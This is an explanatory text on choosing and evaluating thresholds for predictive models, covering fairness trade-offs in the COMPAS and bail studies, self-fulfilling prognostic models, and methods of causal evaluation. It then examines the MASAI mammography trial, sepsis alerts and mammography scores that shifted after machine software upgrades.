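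For a classifier, harm aversion mostly changes m, the harm of a missed case relative to a false alarm. Suppose treatment helps everyone who is ill, the default is to leave people alone, and a hospital gives double weight to harm it causes. A healthy person who is flagged is worse off than under the default, so false alarms count double and an m of 50 becomes 25. The best threshold rises from 2% to about 4%. If the default is instead to test everybody, a missed patient is worse off than under the default, so m becomes 100 and the threshold falls to 1%. A hospital that wants to "first, do no harm" therefore has to specify its default.

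### When mistakes fall on different groups

Even if everyone agrees on m, one group of people may bear more of the mistakes than another. Suppose a court uses a risk tool on 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. In one group 50% will reoffend, and in the other 30% will. The tool's PPV and sensitivity are both 60% in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
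| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A defendant who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm in the first group. No adjustment to the tool can avoid this while the PPV and sensitivity stay at 60%. To see why, start with the true positives, which are the base rate times the sensitivity, as a share of the group. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Multiply the two, then divide by the share of people without the condition:

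false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity, their false positive rates must be proportional to each group's odds of having the condition. The exceptions are a tool that produces no false positives and one that detects no cases. A better tool makes the absolute gap smaller. With a PPV and sensitivity of 90%, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%.

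Chouldechova used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend. The recidivism rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. At those rates, if PPV and sensitivity were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

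A court could equalise the error rates by using a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the base rates are about 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 50% for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and brings its sensitivity close to the first group's, but its PPV falls from 68.5% to about 54%. The two thresholds also imply different harm ratios: a miss is as bad as one false alarm in the first group and 2.3 false alarms in the second. Someone with a 35% risk is flagged in the second group, while someone with a 45% risk in the first is not. Lenders face a similar choice when they consider separate cutoffs for different groups, as do police forces whose face-matching software makes more errors for some groups.

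The identity doesn't determine which of these rates a court should care about. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the false positive rate is a poor measure of how well a group is doing. Suppose police start charging 500 more people from the first group with minor offences, and the tool correctly rates them all as low risk. The same 200 people still get false alarms, but 1,000 people now won't reoffend, so the false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%. The group is nonetheless worse off, because 500 more of its members face charges. Making the predictions less accurate can also lower a group's false positive rate. The court would then detain some people by chance instead of others who were more dangerous.

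Counting the harm in each group separately avoids some of this confusion. In the table, the first group has 200 misses and 200 false alarms per 1,000 defendants, and the second has 120 of each. At any harm ratio, mistakes do 1.7 times as much harm per defendant in the first group, although some of the harm from misses falls on victims outside that group. If the court phoned the people it flags instead of jailing them, the false positive rates would still be 40% and 17%, but a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary call.

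## How can the effect of acting on predictions be measured?

Phoning defendants before their hearings might get more of them to court. A court can't find out how many by testing its risk tool on old cases, because nobody phoned the defendants in those cases. A test set shows how well the tool's scores matched what happened under past decisions, but not what would have happened if the court had acted differently.

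The problem is smaller when the action can't change what the model predicts. A biopsy doesn't affect whether a man has cancer, so a hospital with complete records can count the cancers that a new threshold would catch. But many models predict events that the decision might prevent or cause, such as a death, a missed hearing or a student dropping out. A successful action can then make a correct prediction look wrong. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert with antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the hospital counts the alert as a false alarm.

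*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that introducing a predictive model is a policy change, and that researchers should measure its effects as they would for any other policy. A follow-up, *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), notes that researchers usually look only at the model's score and the outcome. They leave out two steps in between, in which the organisation turns the score into a category such as "high risk" and a person decides what to do.

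### Risk and benefit

The people at highest risk are not always those an action helps most. Suppose a school has 100 places on a tutoring programme and must choose between two groups of 100 students.

| | Drop out without tutoring | Drop out with tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Group B | 40 | 25 | 15 |

A perfectly calibrated model gives students in group A an 80% risk of dropping out and students in group B a 40% risk. A school that tutors the highest-risk students first will start with group A, although tutoring group B would prevent almost four times as many dropouts.

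Raji and colleagues write Y(0) for a person's outcome without the action and Y(1) for the outcome with it. An ordinary risk model estimates the average Y(0) among people with the same recorded facts. The action's benefit is the average difference between Y(0) and Y(1), which is harder to estimate because nobody can observe both for the same person. A risk estimate is enough to decide whether to act when people already know what the action does, just as a rain forecast is enough for someone who knows that umbrellas work.

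An organisation may still prefer to help the people at highest risk. Many US homelessness services use a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, that scores how likely a person is to become homeless again within two years without extra housing support. Prioritising people with the highest scores protects the worst-off, even if others would gain more from the same flat. Raji and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim but want services to choose it openly instead of adopting it along with the software. If the people at highest risk gain little, the service could offer them more intensive support.

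### Harmful predictions that stay accurate

When doctors confuse risk with benefit, their decisions can make a model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients with the best chance of living another six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to it.

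Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it.

| Alive after six months | Slow-growing (500) | Fast-growing (500) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 350 | 250 | 0.60 |
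| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 350 | 150 | 0.70 |

The model gives only two scores, so its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before the new policy, 350 of the 600 survivors had the higher score (58%) and 250 of the 400 patients who died had the lower one (62.5%), so the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, both figures are 70% and the AUC is 0.70. The policy leads to 100 more deaths, and the AUC rises because those deaths are among patients with the lower score.

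Some people might accept a few deaths to spare patients the side effects. But the hospital could have spared just as many patients, with no extra deaths, by stopping radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect and found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects weren't extreme. They also prove that if a treatment never makes the predicted outcome worse, giving it only to patients with a good outlook can't lower the AUC. The proof applies to a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody.

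A calibration check would catch the change in this example. The model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but only 30% of them now survive. The hospital could easily mistake this gap for a modelling error and retrain the model to predict 30%, which would make radiotherapy for these patients look even more pointless.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, it may exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival could then fall further, and the hospital wouldn't notice if better machines had made ECMO worthwhile for them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier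 predictions influenced. This slows the feedback loop, but it leaves the model with less data and can't supply outcomes for a treatment that no similar patient received.

Some of the excluded patients would have died anyway. The prediction changes only how they die, but *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) counts these cases as self-fulfilling too. Doctors see the same result when treatment could have saved the patient, so they can't learn from either death whether treatment would have helped.

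The opposite mistake is to withdraw a model that works. Suppose 500 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 500 have a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the first group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 75 heart attacks. It also brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results for some deployed models, including the widely used sepsis model, might partly reflect successful treatment.

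In a simple setting, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether the policy did harm, provided the analyst knows what doctors did before it.

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at highest risk | Benefit | Harm |
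| No one | Patients at highest risk | Harm | Benefit |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row, so a wider gap between the groups means either the better-off group improved or the worse-off group declined. The researchers offer the table for detecting past harm, not for approving new models. Few hospitals have treated everybody or nobody, and other factors can also change the AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference to the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion applies to models that predict the outcome doctors are trying to change, such as death, but not to models that detect existing cancers.

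### Selective labels

In the radiotherapy example, the hospital at least knows who survived. Often, though, the decision also determines whose outcome anyone sees, a problem called *selective labels*. For example, US judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The court learns whether he would turn up for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

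Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing 100 past defendants. Judges released 70 of them, of whom 14 missed a hearing, and jailed the other 30. If the court had followed the tool, between 14 and 44 of the 100 would have missed a hearing. An analyst could assume that the 30 would have behaved like the 70, which gives a total of 20. But the judges may have jailed those 30 because of something that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

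D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty from work with a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject applicants whom the loan officers had approved, but there were no records for applicants whom the model would have approved and the officers had rejected, because they never received loans. Lenders call filling in these missing outcomes "reject inference".

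In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) partly worked around the problem using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk that New York law then allowed judges to consider. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

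The judges may have known the risk and thought jail was worse. This can be tested because some judges are stricter than others. Which judge hears a case depends mainly on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If strict judges differ only in that they jail people at a lower level of risk, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those whom a lenient judge would release. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. Under the model's ranking, all of these extra people would have come from a high-risk group, but only about a third did.

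The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13.0 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth of judges, and their defendants missed 18.7% fewer court dates. By jailing in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with a jailing rate only 6.3 points higher, or cut missed court dates by 32.9% with the full 13.0-point increase. These estimates are fairly secure because they involve only jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released, and the outcomes for those people are on record.

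The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case. Missed court dates would fall by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or 41.8% fewer people would be in jail with the same rate of missed court dates. Each figure holds one kind of harm fixed, so neither requires a harm ratio. But the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate their outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. This assumes that judges had no important information missing from the data. They got broadly similar results when they assumed that hidden information mattered a great deal, and in data on more than 150,000 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties.

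Judges might also have other aims, but the researchers found that the model could reduce missed court dates, every category of crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. In the simulation, nobody overrules the model. Kleinberg and colleagues say that a real court would use it as an aid and that judges might not always follow it, so 24.7% and 41.8% show the possible improvement rather than the effect of adopting the model.

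### When people overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already had a risk tool. Release rates dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from "release" to "detain", so the judges paid attention to the tool's recommendations. They also often overruled them, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

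A judge who overrules the tool might be more lenient than the tool, or might disagree about which defendants are risky. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

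To estimate how many low-scoring defendants would get into trouble if the tool released all of them, Angelova and colleagues had to account for those whom the judge jailed. They did this by extrapolating from other judges, who get their cases more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low-scoring defendants and 15% of those released get into trouble, while another releases 90% and 16% do. A straight line through these two points gives an estimate of 17% at a release rate of 100%. The estimate depends on the shape assumed for the line beyond the most lenient judge's release rate, but several different shapes gave similar results.

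Overruling the tool raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the usual rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The two groups of judges overruled the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. A rule against overruling the tool would therefore improve the average decision in this city, but it would also discard the decisions of the judges who know something useful.

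The way a tool presents its score also affects decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges got explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may change what a judge risks by a decision, for example by letting her put the blame elsewhere if it goes wrong. By contrast, Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which caseworkers could see which job programme was likely to help each jobseeker most, but largely ignored the advice.

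### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial can measure the effect of giving people scores, including how they respond to them, by comparing what happens with and without the scores. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. In a random share of cases, the court received a pretrial risk assessment with scores from 1 to 6 before deciding whether to require cash bail. In the other cases, it decided without one.

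The trial still has selective labels, but randomisation avoids the problem they cause if the trial compares decisions made with the scores to decisions made without them. Suppose each arm has 1,000 defendants and, for simplicity, the judge either releases or holds each one.

| | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and missed a hearing | 105 | 100 |
| Released and attended | 595 | 620 |

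Nobody knows how many of the defendants in custody would have attended. But randomisation makes the two arms alike, so the total number who would attend if released is about the same in each. In the arm with the scores, 25 more of those people are released, so 25 fewer are jailed needlessly. The scores therefore prevented 5 misses and 25 false alarms, and a court could apply any harm ratio to those numbers.

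Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues proved this result in general in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). As D'Amour explains, the result requires that a defendant's behaviour depends only on the decision about him, not on whether a score influenced that decision or on what happened to other defendants.

In the real trial, Imai and colleagues found that the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and estimated that letting the tool decide alone would have made them less accurate.

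The estimate for the tool alone is less precise because the tool never decided a case. It might have released people whom the judge held, and nobody knows whether they would have missed their hearings. Suppose there are 100 such people among 1,000 defendants, and a missed hearing is twice as bad as a needless detention. Releasing them could remove 100 units of harm or add 200. Under D'Amour's general rule, the width of this range is (1 + m) times the number of such people, where m is the harm of a missed hearing divided by the harm of a needless detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining the outcomes from both arms.

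The finding that the Dane County tool did worse than the judge seems to conflict with the results from New York and the mid-Atlantic city, but the tools and the judges were different. The New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Dane County tool scored each defendant on a short scale. A court can't assume that its tool will do better than its judges just because another tool did so elsewhere.

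### Warnings that change little

A policy can also fail because the action doesn't work, or because nobody takes it. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts for schools which students are likely to leave before graduating. Perdomo and colleagues (2023) found that its scores sorted students accurately by risk. According to Liu and colleagues, the evidence suggests little or no effect on student success. The 2023 study was observational and couldn't rule out a small benefit, but the accuracy of the scores isn't evidence of a large one.

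In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advising and the data together, so the advisers might have achieved much of the gain without predictions. A trial with a third group, who got the same advising without the predictions, could separate the effects of the two.

Without a trial, researchers can sometimes estimate the effect by comparing people just above and just below the decision threshold, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Suppose schools get a warning about every student with a risk score of 50 or more. Students who score 49 and 51 are almost alike, apart from the warning. If 80% of those just below the threshold graduate, compared with 83% of those just above it, the warning probably raised graduation by about 3 points for students near the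 threshold. The method fails if teachers can change a student's score to move it across the threshold, or if something else also changes at 50. It also gives no direct evidence about students with scores of 90, who may need the most help.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can estimate | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The effect of giving people the model, including how they respond to it | Random access to the scores and enough time to see outcomes | Applies to the model, threshold and users in the trial |
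| Regression discontinuity | The effect of a flag near the threshold | A sharp threshold and many cases on both sides | Little evidence about anyone far from the threshold |
| Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers | The effect of a different rule on borderline cases | Nearly random assignment of cases | Must extrapolate to people whom nobody released |
| Off-policy estimate | The effect of a rule that nobody has tried | Records of everything that influenced past decisions | Hidden reasons for those decisions bias the result |
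| Bounds | A range that contains the effect | Weaker assumptions than a single estimate | The range may be too wide to settle the choice |

An *off-policy estimate* uses records from an old policy to predict the results of a new one. Suppose doctors treated 10 of 40 similar patients, and 5 of the 10 survived. If a new policy would treat all 40, each treated patient can stand in for four, and the estimate is 20 survivors. But if the doctors picked the 10 fittest patients and didn't record how fit they were, the estimate is too high. And if doctors have always treated everybody, as in the radiotherapy example, the records contain nobody who could stand in for an untreated patient.

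Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors get the model and others don't, the best test. Randomising patients instead would let a doctor apply what she learned from the scores to patients in the control group. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier but less reliable. New Jersey, for example, introduced a risk assessment for defendants in 2017 as part of a wider effort to reduce cash bail, and Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of the reforms around them.

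Trials of whole policies are practical, as the large trial of AI in mammography shows, but developers update their models more often than anyone can repeat a trial. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose using an old trial to put bounds on the effect of a new model. They run the new model on the people in the old trial and check whether its prediction would have been right for each of them. To find the lowest plausible average outcome, they take each person in turn:

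1. If the new model raises no alert, they use the outcomes of similar people in the trial who also had no alert.
2. If it raises a correct alert that a tested model also raised, and the tested model was no more accurate for such people, they assume the outcome would be at least as good as with the tested model.
3. If it raises a correct alert where the tested models were wrong, they assume the outcome would be at least as good as it was with the wrong prediction.
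4. If none of the available comparisons applies, they assume the worst possible outcome.

The second step assumes that people trust an accurate model more and so follow its alerts more often. When an alert is wrong, extra trust does harm, so the comparison is reversed. Reversing this reasoning gives the upper bound.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on the Dane County defendants, with simulated decisions and outcomes. They rated each outcome from 0 to 1 and treated a missed hearing as ten times as bad as a bail requirement. The imagined trial had raised an alert for scores above 3, which covered 28% of defendants. The new policy lowered the threshold to scores above 1, which covered 80%. Their method bounded the new policy's average outcome between 0.43 and 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. An earlier method gave a range more than twice as wide. A court could tell from the new range whether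 to lower its threshold only if its current policy averaged below 0.43 or above 0.76. For a retrained model that flagged 46% of defendants, the range was narrower, from 0.62 to 0.74.

The simulation included data on whether each defendant would have missed a hearing if released without bail, which a real court lacks. The method suits diagnosis better, because doctors can often find out later what was wrong with every patient.

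It also relies on the assumption that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. This assumption is false for the man with a harmless prostate tumour, who would have been better off if the model had missed it. Zhang and colleagues provide a test that compares average outcomes after correct and incorrect predictions in the old trial. The test can't detect harm to some patients if correct predictions help the others enough to offset it.

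## What has medical screening shown?

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists normally read each one, but radiologists are in short supply. Researchers at Lund University therefore tested a policy in which an AI risk score determines whether a mammogram needs one reader or two. In their MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to this policy or to the usual two readings. Because they compared two complete policies, the results reflect how the radiologists used the scores.

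### The policy in the MASAI trial

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), describe how the policy works:

1. The software gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the mammograms that score 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score. If it is 8 or more, they first read the image unaided and then turn on marks that show where the software found something suspicious.
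4. If a mammogram is in the riskiest 1%, they call the woman back for more tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. In every case a radiologist makes the final decision, and can take a difficult one to a meeting of two radiologists.

The researchers wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers if they knew a score was high, and to raise fewer false alarms if they knew it was low.

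Figures for the first 39,996 women under the AI policy show how well the score directed the second reading. (The software failed to score 306 of them.)

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Only 7% of the women scored 10, but they had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Under a different policy, in which nobody read the mammograms that scored 1 to 7, the programme would have saved 30,464 readings and missed six cancers. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour, so those six cancers took an average of about 100 hours of reading each to find.

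The radiologists often overruled the software. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software put 655 women in the riskiest group over the whole trial, and that the radiologists called back only 39% of them. Calling them all back automatically could have added as many as 400 false alarms to the 772 that occurred.

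### What happened to the women

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those that screening finds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer numbers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

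| | AI policy | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI policy reduced the number of readings by 44%. At 50 an hour, that would save about 970 hours.

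The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower under the AI policy, but this could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The university therefore overstated the result by promising fewer missed cancers in its headline. The researchers had set out to show only that the AI policy would cause at most 20% more interval cancers, and they succeeded.

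That 20% limit is a judgement about harm, and other people might choose a different one. The limit would allow about 19 extra interval cancers among the women in the AI group, at the rate seen in the control group. The policy saved 48,444 readings, so the researchers were in effect willing to risk one more interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, or about 52 hours of a radiologist's time.

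The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, or 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI policy. If the AI policy had found only 262 cancers at screening and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76%.

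The two kinds of cancer together total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of tumours. Some of the gap of 65 may be due to chance, and the rest must be tumours in the control group that nobody has found yet. Some of these will probably be found at a later screening, and others may never cause illness.

The trial can't show whether the AI policy saves lives, because the researchers designed it to count interval cancers, not deaths, and followed the women for only about two years. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the instruction about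 the riskiest 1%, because the AI policy introduced all three together.

Cancer detection has risen less under other policies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares MASAI's 29% rise with the results of two other prospective studies. Detection rose by 4% when a system replaced one of two radiologists, and by 14% when another system assisted a single radiologist in Korea. The review calculates an average for the three but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

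### When finding a cancer does harm

The AI policy found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms. If finding each of those cancers helped the woman who had it, the policy would be better at almost any harm ratio. But some breast tumours, like some prostate tumours, would never have caused illness, and finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*. A woman who is overdiagnosed may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit, yet an ordinary evaluation still counts her as a true positive.

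To include overdiagnosis, the cost table needs separate rows for the two kinds of cancer. Suppose, in units of one false alarm, the harms are:

| | Call her back | Leave her alone |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 1 | 0 |
| Cancer that would make her ill | 20 | 120 |
| Cancer that would never make her ill | 20 | 0 |

Finding a dangerous cancer prevents 100 units of harm, while finding a harmless one causes 20 units of harm through treatment. If every cancer is dangerous, the harm ratio m is 100 and the best threshold is about 1%. If a fifth are harmless, m falls to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76. If half are, m falls to 40 and the best threshold rises to 2.4%. Once more than 83% are harmless, finding cancers does more harm than good, even with no false alarms.

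To compare two policies, we need the share of harmless tumours among the *extra* cancers that one of them finds, which may be higher than the share among all cancers. With these invented costs, MASAI's 76 extra detections do more good than harm unless at least 64 of them are harmless. But the next screening would have found many of the dangerous ones anyway. If finding them earlier saves 10 units each instead of 100, the extra detections do net harm once 26 are harmless.

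The types of cancer give some indication of how dangerous the 76 extra cancers were likely to be. Of these, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and Hernström and colleagues found three of them in each group. There were nine more of intermediate grade and 12 more of high grade, which are more likely to become invasive. The other 53 extra cancers were already invasive. Ten were "triple-negative", an aggressive type, but 33 were of the lowest grade.

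An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible for the aggressive tumours. But a tumour that would never have caused trouble would probably also be small and confined to the breast, so size and spread can't distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis.

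Longer follow-up could help show whether the extra cancers were dangerous ones found early or harmless ones. If they were dangerous, the number found in the control group should catch up as its own tumours grow and doctors find them, but if they were harmless, the gap should remain. This comparison works only while the control group continues to have screening without AI. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI, which could find the same kinds of harmless tumours in the control group and close the gap even if the extra cancers were harmless.

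### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

MASAI's software redirected work that radiologists were already doing, whereas a hospital alert usually gives staff extra work. The best-known example of such an alert is the sepsis model made by Epic, a US company that sells medical record systems. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 an outside evaluation by Wong and others found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, as Liu and colleagues recount. Alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model, which caught 33%, was not much better than chance.

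One possible reason for the poor results is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so she may learn nothing new from an alert based on that order.

Frequent false alerts can also cause *alert fatigue*, in which staff respond to a smaller share of alerts, including the correct ones. Lowering a model's threshold can then mean that fewer patients get help, even though its sensitivity rises. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model raises 100 alerts a month, of which 25 are correct, and nurses follow up 80% of them. They reach 20 patients with sepsis. The hospital lowers the threshold to catch more cases and gets 400 alerts, of which 40 are correct. If the nurses now follow up only 40%, they reach 16 patients.

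Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because the new version's scores are unreliable for them. These patients were 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as misses, sensitivity falls to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

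An alert is useful only if it comes before doctors have noticed the problem. For half of the patients it correctly flagged, the new version's alert came at least 1.4 hours before the doctors' first relevant test or antibiotic order at Emory, and at least 7.1 hours before it at Michigan. This could matter a great deal, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But staff would have to check many false alerts to gain that time, because only one in 24 to one in 69 high scores, depending on the health system, came within four hours before sepsis began.

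These results don't show how many patients the new version helped. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy and timing of the scores, and Tuttle and colleagues studied the model while it was running silently, so no doctor could respond to it or tire of it. The evidence for some other sepsis systems is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues mention that treatment increased after one was introduced and that deaths fell after another was, though the evidence on deaths comes only from a before-and-after comparison.

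### The same threshold with different scores

A well-chosen threshold can stop working well if the classifier's scores shift. This happened when researchers ran a commercial AI system on three years of past mammograms from a screening service in north-east Scotland. At the vendor's preset threshold, 48% of women would have been called back, compared with the 5% the service actually called back. The vendor then used some of the local mammograms to set a higher threshold.

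With the new threshold, the number of recalls still jumped on each of four mammography machines, at a different date for each, which matched an upgrade to that machine's software. Nobody had changed the AI system or its threshold at those dates.

| Share of women called back each month | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the same threshold | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

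The upgrade had roughly the same effect as sharply lowering the threshold, although nobody had decided to do that. The vendor corrected the problem by setting a threshold of 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for images from after it. Together these brought the recall rate down to 13%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. The software would have flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 86% for the first reader.

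Google had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set a threshold using mammograms from 2016 and then ran the company's AI silently at 12 sites in 2023. With that threshold, the AI would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC did not reveal this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and it was 0.98 on both the old and the new images.

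The researchers noticed the extra recalls after about two weeks and raised the threshold. A fall in scores would be harder to catch, because the first sign would be fewer recalls, which a busy clinic might welcome, and some of the missed cancers would appear only years later.

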